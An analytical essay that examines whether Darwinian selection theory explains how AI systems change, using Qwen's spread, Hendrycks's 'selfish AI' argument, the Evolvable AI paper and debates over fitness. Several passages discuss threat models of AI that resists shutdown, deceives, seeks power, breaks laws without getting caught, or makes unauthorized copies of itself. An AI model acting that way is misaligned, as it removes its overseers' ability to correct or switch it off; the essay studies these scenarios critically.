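# Does Generalized Darwinism Explain How AI Changes, or Only Redescribe It?

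## Darwin's three conditions and the claim that AI meets them

Generalized Darwinism is the thesis that variation, inheritance and selection explain change in every population of entities that vary and pass on their traits, living or not. Its defenders have applied it to business firms, customs, languages and ideas. More recently, some writers on AI risk have applied it to AI systems, and a few conclude that competition will fill the world with selfish AIs. Their critics mostly grant that AI systems differ and that some spread faster than others, but they doubt that describing this in Darwin's terms teaches us much more.

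Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows the difficulty. Alibaba publishes the models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download, run and alter them. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that in August 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share such models, counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads for the year. Fortune (2026) gives 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Developers had also published 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, models made by changing Qwen's weights, for instance through further training. Constellation Research, quoting the same Hugging Face report, puts the growth at 180 to 210 new derivatives a day. Alibaba's own totals are higher, and Hugging Face's exclude private copies and downloads from other sites, but Qwen ranks first either way.

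In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the biologist Rob Brooks argues that modern AI systems "already meet these conditions" for evolution because people can copy models, models differ in their parameters, architecture and training data, and some variants perform in ways that make reuse more likely. By this reasoning, one could say that selection favoured Alibaba's Qwen models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* explains Qwen's success more plainly, without Darwinian ideas. Alibaba released the models in many sizes and for many tasks and updated them often, and developers kept reusing them as components. This account is compatible with Brooks's argument, so it is unclear what the word "selection" adds.

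### Three conditions and no genes

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, which Hendrycks (2023) restates for non-biologists in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Individuals in a population differ in their traits (variation). Later individuals tend to resemble the earlier ones they come from (heredity, which Hendrycks calls "retention"). Individuals with different traits multiply or persist at different rates (differential fitness). Under the minimal definition, natural selection occurs wherever all three conditions hold.

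Suppose 100 animals live in a cold place, 50 with long fur and 50 with short. The long-furred animals leave an average of 1.2 surviving young each and the short-furred 0.8. The young have the same fur length as their parents, and the parents then die. The next generation has 60 long-furred animals and 40 short-furred, and in the one after that, about 69 percent have long fur. The proportions change because long-furred animals leave more young, not because any animal grows a longer coat. This change depends on all three conditions. If all the animals have the same fur, there are no proportions to change. If a parent's fur has no bearing on its offspring's, the extra young of the long-furred animals are no more likely than other young to have long fur. And if both kinds leave equally many young, the split stays at 50 to 50, apart from chance.

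Darwin's three conditions do not depend on DNA or any other biological feature. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, define selection in terms that fit any population, as a process that turns an earlier set of entities into a later set, where each later member resembles some earlier one and the frequencies depend on how the entities' properties fare in their environment. They point out that Darwin's principles predate both the merger of Darwinism with genetics in the 1940s and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953. Hendrycks adds that the Price equation, an identity that splits the change in the average value of a trait in a population into a selection term and a transmission term, contains no reference to biology. Darwin applied selection to the elements of language and to the moral dispositions of tribes, and by 1899 Walter Bagehot, David Ritchie and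 Thorstein Veblen had extended it to customs, nations and firms.

The biologist Richard Dawkins named the general idea "Universal Darwinism" in 1983. The economists Hodgson and Knudsen defend it as "Generalized Darwinism" and describe the populations it covers. The entities in these populations are similar in kind but not identical. They wear out or die, face local scarcity, and can keep workable solutions to their problems and pass them on. Business firms fit this description, and so do the self-replicating automata that the mathematician John von Neumann imagined. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that any explanation of how such a population changes must account for where variety comes from and what renews it, how solutions pass from one entity to another, and why some entities last longer or leave more copies. In their view, even when people deliberately invent the variants and choose among them,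 someone must still explain why some variants prevailed.

Lewontin's conditions are sufficient for selection to happen, whereas this thesis is about explanation. Hodgson and Knudsen claim that the three principles are always necessary to explain such a population but never sufficient, because each case also needs its own detailed mechanisms, such as genetic recombination in animals or the copying of habits and rules in firms. A reader can accept everything Lewontin wrote and still doubt, as some economists do, that the abstract principles explain anything once the mechanisms are known.

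The description also fits AI models less well than it fits firms. A file of weights needs no food and does not wear out, and downloading a copy leaves no less for anyone else. The scarce resources are developers' time, customers' money and the computing power to run models. If models struggle for existence, they struggle for these resources, and human choice plays the role that cold played in the fur example.

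### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known Darwinian argument about AI risk comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, though the thought is not Hendrycks's alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected natural selection to favour systems that put their own survival first if developers did not program advanced AIs correctly, in a remark that the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich quote at the head of *The Selfish Machine*. Hendrycks's version has a structure that one can lay out in steps:

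1. AIs will differ from one another, later AIs will retain traits of earlier ones, and different AIs will spread at different rates.
2. Natural selection will therefore act on AIs, and it may become a dominant force in their development, since competition weakens the measures by which humans would otherwise shape them.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the special circumstances that favour altruism in nature are unlikely to hold for AIs in their dealings with humans.
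4. So the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks argues only briefly that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions, because the conditions are easy to meet as he defines them. Users, companies and armies want different things from AI, so there will be many AIs and they will differ. Any similarity between one version and the next counts as retention, and "fitness" means the degree to which an AI propagates. Almost any line of products would meet these definitions, including web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claims that selection may dominate and that it produces selfishness.

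The case for dominance rests on competition. Companies will give AI agents open-ended goals with side-constraints. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it will generally do better over many tasks, and rivals will copy it or lose ground. Oversight also costs money, and after months without a correction, managers see it as waste and remove it. Once AIs design other AIs, the first human designers' intentions matter less with each generation, and generations may be very short.

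That is a forecast, and Hendrycks supports it with some history. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ran on explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself several games and would have beaten Deep Blue easily, but nobody can inspect its reasoning in the same way. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned or foreseen. Hendrycks concludes that the fittest models have had fewer and fewer safety properties. The history does show developers giving up transparency for performance, but an opaque system is not necessarily selfish. The history is also weaker evidence that selection caused the change, since the researchers who moved to deep learning knew what they were giving up and judged the exchange worthwhile.

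The evidence for selfishness comes from animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and the killers' genes would soon displace a gene for kindness to all cubs. Cuckoos leave other birds to raise their young. For AI, the parallel is two systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in an organization's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. Operators will eventually switch off the first, and the second will remain. This can happen without anyone wanting an AI that resists shutdown, which makes the example more interesting than the one about lawbreaking agents, where somebody chose the looser constraint.

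Hendrycks uses "selfish" as a technical term for behaviour that increases the propagation of an entity's own information, often at the expense of others, and explicitly excludes any need for conscious intent. A liver fluke is selfish in this sense, and an AI that automates a task and leaves a human jobless often is too. The definition avoids speculation about machine motives, but it also makes the conclusion less serious, because a harmless bookkeeping program that displaced some clerks would qualify. The catastrophic risks Hendrycks later describes come from AIs that deceive people, seek power and resist deactivation. A further argument is needed to show that these particular behaviours, rather than usefulness or low price, make an AI spread. Hendrycks's introduction also describes selfish AIs at one point as having "no motivation to cooperate with humans", a claim about motives that the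 behavioural definition does not support.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published a second Darwinian warning, *Evolvable AI*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They write about AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cattle. In their ecosystem scenario, the criteria emerge from an open environment, and human control erodes.

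The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system for improving coding agents, is an example of breeding in software. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on two sets of programming problems. Agents that score well are used to produce further versions. Müller and colleagues regard this as a step towards an ecosystem, partly because the process also improves the system's ability to write code. Boudry replies that humans picked the tests, and that reply seems right given the definition of a breeder scenario.

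The standard example for ecosystems is Tierra, which Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, published by The Brighter Side of News, describes how Tierra's self-replicating programs competed for memory and processor time, with no goal written in by hand. Parasites appeared that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. This is good evidence that cheating can arise without anyone intending it, even among very simple programs. But Tierra's programs replicated on their own, whereas people make nearly all the copies of today's commercial models.

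Müller and colleagues do not think breeding is safe either. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which did not affect their ability to control the herd, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which may greatly affect their ability to control it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* illustrates this contrast with a figure from the paper. Boudry and Friederich are more optimistic about domestication because breeders can also select for docility.

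Qwen does not fit either scenario well. People make the copies and decide what to build on, which resembles breeding, but no single person sets the criteria. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues write that, for open-weight models, easy copying and a crowd of users, hobbyists and competitors look "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders. Both descriptions are accurate. A farmer usually controls both the copying and the criteria, but with open models people can control the copying without controlling the criteria.

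The biologists claim less about present-day AI than Hendrycks does. Hendrycks already reads the past few decades of AI as a record of the fittest models winning, while Müller and colleagues write in their abstract that evolvable AI "may soon emerge". Boudry accused them of overstating how near the danger was. In their July response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which models exploited security holes to make unauthorized copies. They write that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but that it could open the way to an ecosystem scenario.

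### Three separate questions

Brooks's "already" and the biologists' "soon" mostly reflect different standards for what counts as evolution, rather than a disagreement about facts. It helps to separate three questions that the word "selection" tends to merge.

One question is whether AI meets the conditions. By Lewontin's minimal standard, Qwen clearly does: its derivatives differ, they inherit most of their weights, and developers adopt some far more than others. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose a stricter check of whether a system can create new instances of itself autonomously, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in the copies, what produces variation, what selection pressures act on it, and what access it has to the outside world. Qwen would fail the first part of this check because people do the copying. Regulators can reasonably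 argue about how strict the standard should be, but much of the dispute over AI and evolution would remain whatever they decided.

A population can also meet all three conditions while selection changes it very little. Suppose the open models in use at the end of a year are much better at mathematics than those in use at the start. Selection accounts for the improvement if users moved from weak models to strong ones, but not if Alibaba and its rivals retrained the models people were already using. Lewontin's conditions can hold whatever share of the improvement came from each. Hendrycks's claim that selection may be a dominant force in AI development is about how much of the change selection accounts for, so supporting it requires measuring that share as well as observing that AIs vary, inherit and spread unequally.

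Calling a change "selection" does not always add information. Hendrycks retells the history of web browsers in Darwinian terms. Internet Explorer became slow, insecure and incompatible with many sites, people stopped using it, and Microsoft built its successor on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Without the words "propagation" and "extinct", the story still has all its causes. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that a general language model has "near-zero fitness" at handling physical objects, which means that the model would be bad at it. The term could add information about AI that survives because it is awkward to switch off. If such systems did spread through companies whose managers had never asked for them and would have preferred not to have them, nobody would have expected it from knowing what every buyer wanted.

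## What a general selection theory adds to an explanation

Evolutionary economists, who study how firms, technologies and industries change over time, have long argued about what the word "selection" adds to their explanations. Stoelhorst (2008), in *Darwinian Foundations for Evolutionary Economics*, sorts them into three camps. Some, such as Richard Nelson, treat variation, selection and retention only as a useful guide to thinking. Others, including Hodgson and Knudsen, hold that economic change really is Darwinian. Ulrich Witt and Christian Cordes accept that natural selection shaped human nature but deny that Darwin's principles describe how economies change. None of them was writing about AI, but most of their arguments apply to it too.

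### The claim that there is no alternative

Hodgson and Knudsen write that "there exists no alternative" to variation, inheritance and selection for explaining how complex populations evolve. This goes further than saying Darwin is useful to economists. They repeat the claim in their 2010 book *Darwin's Conjecture*, where they write that there is "no known alternative to Darwinism as a general framework" (quoted in Tang 2017, *Toward Generalized Evolutionism*).

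They also define selection very broadly, writing that any explanation of why some customs or institutions outlast others "must come under the general rubric of selection". By this definition, an economist who explains the decline of small shipyards by the price of steel has given a selection explanation, even if the economist never thought of Darwin. The claim is hard to refute because nearly every rival explanation of unequal survival already counts as a selection explanation.

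Hodgson and Knudsen defend generalized Darwinism against three supposed rivals. The economist John R. Commons thought that institutions change by artificial selection, as when a breeder chooses which animals to mate. Hodgson and Knudsen answer that artificial selection is still selection, that the breeder's preferences also have causes, and that institutions run by deliberate choice still compete with one another. Other economists appeal to self-organization, the emergence of order without a plan, as in language or common law. Hodgson and Knudsen reply that this explains how an order forms but not why it outlasts others. Still others call social change Lamarckian, meaning that people and firms pass on what they acquire during their lives. Hodgson and Knudsen respond that if everything acquired were heritable, babies would inherit their parents' wrinkles, so some process must keep the useful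 acquisitions and drop the harmful ones.

These replies show that selection can operate alongside choice, self-organization and learning, but not how much of any outcome selection accounts for. Tang makes the related point that even if every explanation of social change needs a Darwinian component, it does not follow that economists should use only Darwinism.

### Generalization and analogy

*In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes generalization from analogy to address economists' reasons for distrusting comparisons with biology, such as that firms have no DNA and do not mate. An analogy uses one domain as the model for another. The Phillips Machine, for example, simulated flows of money with water in transparent tubes, and it misleads wherever money behaves unlike water. Generalizing means looking for a principle that many different things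 share, without giving any of them priority. The laws of motion, for example, apply to planets, rockets and billiard balls despite their differences. Living things also reproduce in very different ways, so a principle broad enough for all of biology may well be broad enough for firms.

This is a good answer to the objection that AI models have no genes, but it leaves open whether the generalization is useful. One standard for judging a theory is unification, meaning how many different facts it explains with few principles. Newton's laws do well by this standard because they let anyone who knows the masses, positions, speeds and forces calculate the path of a planet or a ball. But nobody can work out how an industry will develop from the principles of variation, inheritance and selection. Aldrich and colleagues accept this. They call the principles a "meta-theory", a framework for more specific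 explanations, and note that biology and the social sciences need many more of these than physics does. In their example, natural selection alone cannot explain why some birds have dull plumage and others colourful plumage, so biologists add camouflage in some cases and competition for mates in others. The general principle fits both kinds of bird and gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

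Aldrich and colleagues claim some practical benefits. Researchers who adopt the framework have to say exactly what their units are and distinguish inheritance from contagion. Laughter spreading through a room is contagion, because the people could already laugh, whereas inheritance gives the recipient a new capacity that it can pass on. For AI, this would separate a passing fashion for chatbots from the training of one model on another's outputs, which can give the trained model abilities that its own derivatives keep. Aldrich and colleagues also suggest that ideas about isolation may transfer from biology, since groups cut off from the majority tend to diverge, whether they are species or communities of speakers. These benefits are modest, and a careful researcher could get most of them without accepting that there is no alternative to Darwin.

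### Objections and replies

Levit, Hossfeld and Witt (2011), in *Can Darwinism be "Generalized" and of what use would this be?*, argue that the three principles are not distinctively Darwinian. Biologists who believed in orthogenesis, the theory that variation pushes each line of descent in one direction, often accepted selection as well. More important here, they argue that the specific hypotheses needed for any real explanation of economic change can't be derived from the abstract principles or found more easily with their help.

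This complaint relies on a second standard, that an explanation should identify a cause that could have been different and what would have happened if it had been. Cold explains the spread of long fur because long fur would have brought no such advantage in a warm place. "Selection" is not an additional cause that anyone could change separately from the cold. Someone who wants to slow the spread of a certain kind of AI needs to know which conditions give it an advantage, as cold does for long fur, and the general theory does not identify them.

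Aldrich and colleagues reply that a principle can be valid but insufficient. Hodgson and Knudsen (2013), in *Darwin's Conjecture Blog*, describe their theory as a way of organizing other theories and raising questions. Levit, Hossfeld and Witt could accept this and still doubt that the questions lead anywhere new. To answer them, a generalized Darwinist would need to show that the principles had led someone to a hypothesis that economists would otherwise have missed. The best candidate may be Hodgson and Knudsen's argument that complexity can build up only if whatever carries information from one generation to the next is copied with few errors. They observe that social systems have grown complex much faster than biological ones over the past 10,000 years. The condition about copying errors is specific enough to investigate, but they acknowledge that the historical observation is only consistent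 with it. They end by calling for more empirical work and for "middle-range theory", meaning theory about particular kinds of case.

In *On the Explanatory Power of Generalized Darwinism*, Scholz and Reydon (2013) say that generalized Darwinists specify little about what their theory is supposed to explain beyond "change processes in industries". Biologists, by contrast, use evolution to explain the diversity of organisms and how well they suit their surroundings. Organizational ecology, which studies populations of organizations, tries to explain, among other things, why there are so many kinds of organization and how often they open, change and close.

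Five years earlier, Stoelhorst had proposed that Darwinism explains adaptive fit, variety from common origins and the gradual build-up of adaptive complexity. The list leaves out "change over time" as too vague. Wings make flight possible, but flight comes after wings and so cannot have caused them. Stoelhorst explains that selection solves this problem with a feedback loop: ancestors whose wings worked left more offspring, so today's birds have wings because of what earlier wings did. Stoelhorst takes the requirement for feedback from Jon Elster, who holds that a practice's benefit to a group explains the practice only if the benefit feeds back through the group and keeps the practice going.

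The best case for thinking that selection adds something is that it can explain why a trait is present by citing the trait's effects, without a designer who foresaw them. But AI models have designers. Elster's original conditions for such an explanation also required that the people involved neither intend the benefit nor recognize its connection with the practice, and Stoelhorst's version omits those conditions. If developers add a feature because they expect customers to like it, their expectation explains why it is there, without any need for feedback from earlier survivors.

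Scholz and Reydon also object to how generalized Darwinists define populations. Biologists define a population as a reproductive community, whereas generalized Darwinists define a population of firms by the key traits its members share. Under that definition, a firm that changes one of those traits may drop out of the population, so evolution within the population can produce only small novelties. If the population is video-rental shops, a shop that switches to streaming has left the population, and the switch cannot count as an innovation within it.

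In a parallel exchange about organizational ecology, Reydon and Scholz argued that Denise Dollimore's proposed repair did not solve the main problem. Dollimore (2014) answered that they were insisting on direct biological analogies. The central question was whether business has suitable "replicators", the things that get copied, and "interactors", the entities whose success or failure in their environment determines how much copying occurs. Dollimore points to empirical studies of business populations as a source of both. Populations are easier to define for AI models than for firms. A population can be a base model with its later versions and fine-tuned derivatives, and a derivative still belongs to it however much its abilities change. Scholz and Reydon also put the burden of proof on those who say that change outside biology is Darwinian, and ask for worked examples. That seems fair for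 AI too, since knowing which models descend from which does not explain why some lineages grew.

Witt and Cordes start from human beings rather than abstract principles. According to their continuity hypothesis, biological evolution gave people dispositions that still make culture and economic life possible and limit the forms they can take. Within those limits, economies change in their own ways. In *Generic Features of Evolution and Its Continuity*, Witt calls it problematic to borrow Darwinian concepts for other domains, and sees economic evolution as driven by the emergence and spread of novelty.

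Hodgson and Knudsen reply that they "fully agree" that nature grounds and constrains social evolution, and say this is compatible with their own view. Vromen (2008), in *Ontological issues in evolutionary economics*, also doubts that the two positions are rivals. Generalized Darwinists ask what evolution in different domains has in common, while Witt and Cordes ask how biological evolution bears on later economic change. Vromen thinks the continuity hypothesis is more useful to economists building theories of consumption and production, but finds it unclear what Darwinian theory contributed to that usefulness. Stoelhorst is more critical of Witt, objecting that "novelty emerges and spreads" only describes what happens and lacks an explicit causal logic.

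One remaining disagreement is that Witt thinks the spread of novelty matters more than selection in cultural change. Aldrich and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim about which of the two terms in the Price equation is larger, and "not a test of the principles of generalized Darwinism". They add that without selection, useless novelties would never disappear. But their reply doesn't establish how large selection's share is, so generalized Darwinism, even if correct, doesn't support Hendrycks's claim that selection may come to dominate AI development.

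Vromen's own objection is that the defenders saved their thesis by removing its content. When Witt, Cordes and Guido Buenstorf complained that it still contained features peculiar to biology, Hodgson and Knudsen fell back on a version so general that Vromen calls it "virtually vacuous". The standard here is whether a theory rules anything out, because no outcome can count in favour of a theory that is compatible with all of them.

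The thesis has some content. Hodgson and Knudsen's definition of selection excludes both the development of a single entity and change due to chance, which biologists call drift. So anyone who says a product spread by selection is at least denying that it spread by luck. Aldrich and colleagues also say that critics could challenge them by arguing that economies do not contain populations of the right kind, that one can explain such populations without the three principles, or that applying the principles carefully produces nothing useful. But selection is defined so broadly that it is hard to imagine an explanation without it.

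Vromen (2010), in *Heterogeneous economic evolution*, recommends a narrower idea of Darwinism, inspired by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Some economic processes would then be model cases of Darwinian change, others Darwinian only in a minimal sense, and some not Darwinian at all. A researcher who called a process Darwinian could then be wrong, so the claim would be worth checking. Hodgson and Knudsen also made their theory more specific in *Darwin's Conjecture* by identifying habits and routines as replicators that carry instructions for how their hosts develop. *Overqualified* (2012), a review of the book, objects that relying on replicators limits how general the account can be. Both points are reasonable, because each requirement that generalized Darwinists add makes their thesis more informative but reduces the number of cases it applies to.

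### A coding assistant gains users

Suppose the share of a country's programmers who use a certain AI coding assistant rises from 10 to 30 percent in a year. Saying that the market selected this assistant means that assistants differed, that this one gained on the others, and that the gain was not due to luck. A rival company would learn almost nothing from this about what to change, and a customer could not tell whether the rise will continue. A useful explanation needs four more pieces of information.

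A selection explanation needs a unit, because "the assistant" could mean the product a company sells or the language model it runs on, which may come from elsewhere. If the company replaces that model with a competing one, the product can keep gaining users while the original model loses all of them.

It also needs a trait. Perhaps this assistant runs a project's tests before offering the programmer a change, and most of its rivals do not.

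A selection explanation also has to include how later versions inherit the trait. If the company trained the model to run tests, people who download and adapt the model may get the behaviour too. If the behaviour comes from the software around the model, they will not get it, but a rival that imitates the software will.

Finally, there must be a reason the trait helps the assistant spread. Teams that use the assistant might waste less time repairing faulty changes, and so renew their subscriptions and recommend it to others.

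With these details filled in, the explanation can turn out to be wrong. The assistant should gain most among teams that already have good tests for it to run. If the company turned off the feature for a random half of its customers, that half should cancel at a higher rate than the rest. If the assistant instead spread because it came free with an editor most employers had already bought, adoption should follow the editor's licences, teams with no tests should take it up just as quickly, and turning off the feature should make little difference. "The market selected it" is true in both cases, but a company that wanted to copy the success would have to do quite different things in each.

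Generalized Darwinists ask for much of this detail themselves. Stoelhorst requires a Darwinian theory to specify its units as well as its mechanisms of variation, selection and retention. Levit, Hossfeld and Witt could fairly answer that the facts about tests and licences provide the explanation. The selection account adds the link between those facts and the changing make-up of the population, but only once someone has supplied the facts.

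Evidence that a feature gave an assistant an advantage has to come from something other than the assistant's success. Otherwise, an analyst could pick out a feature of any winner and call it the advantage. Hodgson and Knudsen define fitness as a propensity to be copied, partly to avoid this circular reasoning, but the reasoning is still circular if the only evidence of the propensity is the number of copies.

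Under the working test, a selection account explains a change when someone can specify the unit, the trait, how the trait is inherited and why it aids spread, all independently of the outcome. Hendrycks's example of an AI system that survives because it is awkward to switch off passes most of this test. The unit is an installed system, and the trait is its entanglement in an organization's daily work, which an auditor could measure before anyone tried to remove it. The advantage is that managers leave the system in place to avoid the trouble of removing it. The example is weakest on inheritance, because a system that stays in place has outlasted others but has not yet produced any successors. Hodgson and Knudsen call this subset selection, because the later population is what remains of the earlier one, and they point out that it cannot generate anything new. For AI systems to become more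 entangled from one generation to the next, developers would have to build new systems from the survivors or copy whatever made them hard to remove.

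## Whether "the fittest AI spreads" could be false

An AI system that survives because nobody wants to bother removing it has an advantage that an auditor could describe beforehand. Darwinian writing about AI often doesn't identify the advantage beforehand, which leaves it open to an old complaint. If "the fittest AIs" just means the AIs that spread most, then "the fittest AIs spread" cannot be false, and nobody learns anything from it. A claim is also hard to prove false if its conditions are so loose that almost any technology meets them. Both complaints apply to parts of Hendrycks's argument, but not to all of it.

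### Fitness as a count of copies

Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains that opponents of natural selection have long called it an empty tautology, and that biologists have often helped them by defining fitness as reproductive success. C. H. Waddington wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation" (gametes are eggs and sperm). Under this definition, the survival of the fittest means that whatever leaves the most offspring leaves the most offspring. Biologists had a sensible reason to define fitness this way, because they can count offspring but have no instrument for measuring how well an animal suits its environment.

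The best-known critic was Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. In 1974 he argued that evolutionary theory contains no testable laws and is therefore a "metaphysical research programme". He meant this partly as a compliment, because he thought that natural selection raised detailed problems in many fields and showed what an acceptable solution would look like. In 1978 he announced a "recantation", which Matt (2010) quotes in *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin’s theory of evolution*. He had changed his mind about whether the theory was testable, but still believed that it worked as a research programme. *Popper's Shifting Appraisal of Evolutionary Theory* (2017) argues, however, that he never changed his mind about the substance of his original claim.

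A framework can be useful to researchers without being testable, and Hodgson and Knudsen claim roughly this for generalized Darwinism when they present it as a way of organizing other theories. But a forecast of danger has to be testable. Hendrycks compares predicting the traits of future AIs with predicting eclipses before anyone fully understood gravity. An eclipse prediction, however, gives a date, so it is wrong if no eclipse happens that day.

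Hendrycks defines an AI system's fitness as its "degree of propagation", which is Waddington's definition applied to software. Calling the number of copies fitness is fine, but that number can't then explain why the system spread. "Qwen spread because it was fitter" would only repeat that Qwen spread.

A similar problem affects the word "selfish". Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that spreads an entity's own information, often at others' expense. Given the definition of fitness, "the fittest AIs will be selfish" then comes close to "the AIs that spread most behave in ways that help them spread". If selfishness required harm to others, the claim could be false, because the most widespread AIs might benefit nearly everyone who deals with them. But with "often" in the definition, it is hard to say what would count against the claim.

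Hendrycks also treats as true by definition the claim that an AI that fails to preserve itself is less likely to spread. If preserving itself only means continuing to exist, the claim is true but implies nothing about how the AI behaves. If it means resisting deletion, the claim isn't true by definition and may be false. The files that hold Qwen's weights do nothing to resist deletion, yet Qwen is the most downloaded family of open models.

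### Fitness as a disposition

To avoid this circularity, the philosophers of biology Robert Brandon, in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty, in 1979, proposed that fitness is a propensity, a disposition that shows itself with some probability. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and if it does break, its fragility helps explain why. In the same way, an animal can be disposed to leave many young and still die without any. On the early definition, one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring. Expected fitness and realised fitness can therefore differ, so it is no longer a tautology that the fitter organism left more young.

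This answers only part of the complaint, because "the fitter organism will probably leave more offspring" still sounds like "fragile things tend to break", which is true because of what "fragile" means. More specific statements are informative, such as "this glass is fragile" or "long fur raises the number of surviving young in a cold place". Brandon accepted something like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats the theory as a recipe for research rather than a set of general laws, and it yields testable claims only when a biologist fills in the details for a particular population.

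A principle that cannot be false may still be part of an explanation. In the fur example, it follows from arithmetic alone that the animals with more surviving young become a larger share of the herd. That arithmetic connects the effects of the cold to the make-up of the herd, but someone still has to find out that the cold has those effects.

### Two identical assistants

Suppose two companies sell the same AI assistant under different names, Alder and Birch. The model, the interface and the price are identical. A phone maker installs Alder on 50 million phones, while anyone who wants Birch has to find and download it. A year later, Alder has 30 million users and Birch has 3 million.

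Alder is ten times as fit on Hendrycks's definition. The propensity view gives the two assistants the same expected fitness in any environment they share, because they have the same traits. If the phone maker had installed Birch instead, the numbers would probably have been reversed. Someone who looked only at the user counts and searched for Alder's superior qualities would probably report some, even though it has none.

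The example is a commercial version of one that Michael Scriven published in 1959, in which one of two identical twins has fewer children because of bad luck. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether the twins are equally fit. Sober (2020) replies in *Fitness and the Twins* that evolutionary theory doesn't require an answer, because natural selection is fundamentally about the fitness of traits rather than of particular individuals. For AI assistants too, the useful comparison is between those that have a trait and those that lack it, and Alder and Birch have the same software traits.

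Being installed by default could count as a trait of a product, since a contract with a phone maker is no accident and can give the product a lasting advantage. But the contract belongs to the company. If the company replaces the model inside Alder with a completely different one, the new model gets the 50 million phones and the old one gets none. A developer who copies Alder's weights does not get the contract. An analyst may therefore be right that selection favoured products with default contracts, but this gives no reason to expect that AI models in general will come to resemble the one in Alder.

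### Finding the disposition before the outcome

One difficulty with the propensity view itself is that a higher average number of offspring does not always mean greater fitness. In an example from Brandon, one organism has two offspring every year, while another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two a year, but population growth depends on multiplying the yearly numbers, not adding them. If every descendant follows its ancestor's pattern and parents die after reproducing, the first organism has 16 descendants alive after four years and the second has 9. The same arithmetic would apply to two open models if the number of derivatives of one doubled every year, while the other's stayed level one year and tripled the next.

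Biologists have found many such complications. Variation in offspring numbers usually lowers fitness, but sometimes raises it. Brandon therefore put into the definition an unspecified function of the variation, to be worked out case by case. In 2013, Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a definition that avoids the known counterexamples:

F = exp [ lim t→∞ (1/t) ∫ Pr(ω) · ln φ(ω,t) dω ]

Here ω is a possible line of descent from an individual, Pr(ω) is its probability, and φ(ω,t) is its size at time t. The formula averages the logarithm of the size over all possible lines, divides by t, and takes the limit as t goes to infinity. The exponential turns the result back into a growth factor. An organism certain to have exactly one offspring per generation has a fitness of 1. An organism with equal chances of having none or two also averages one, but its line will eventually die out, so it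 is less fit.

The formula gives "expected fitness" a precise meaning under certain conditions, one of which is that the population does not behave chaotically. It would be hard to apply to AI, because an assistant may last only two years and each new release changes the market for all the others. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends a definition that suits AI better. It defines fitness as a probabilistic ability to survive and reproduce, based on heritable physical traits, in a particular environment and population and over a specified number of generations. An analyst using this definition would have to state the environment and the period, and so would at least have to decide whether Alder's fitness meant its fitness on phones sold with it installed.

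Even a good definition of fitness doesn't provide a way to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which biologists estimate that two populations differ in fitness by a ratio of 7 to 3, but the next generation's offspring come out at 5 to 5. The mismatch may be due to chance, a wrong estimate, or both. If the estimate came from counting earlier generations, the biologists need to know whether chance produced those counts too. They could check still earlier counts, but the same doubt applies to those and to any before them.

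The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose seven new users chose Alder last year for every three who chose Birch, and this year the numbers are equal. If millions of people decided separately, chance alone would hardly ever produce such a swing, but a single decision by a phone maker or one widely shared video could. Last year's ratio may have reflected such an event too, so it is poor evidence of a lasting disposition.

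To avoid circularity, we need some evidence of the disposition that does not come from counting. Philosophers call the relevant notion ecological fitness, meaning how well an organism's traits solve the problems it faces in its environment. Critics object that nobody can list all these problems, and that if they all reduce to leaving descendants, the circularity returns. For a product, it is easier to name one problem and measure one trait. Suppose testers find before launch that Birch, now running a newer model, gets 5 percent of everyday questions wrong and Alder gets 10 percent wrong. The phone maker then installs Alder on a random half of its phones and Birch on the other half. An analyst who thinks accuracy helps assistants spread should predict that, after six months, more owners of the Birch phones will still be using the assistant they were given.

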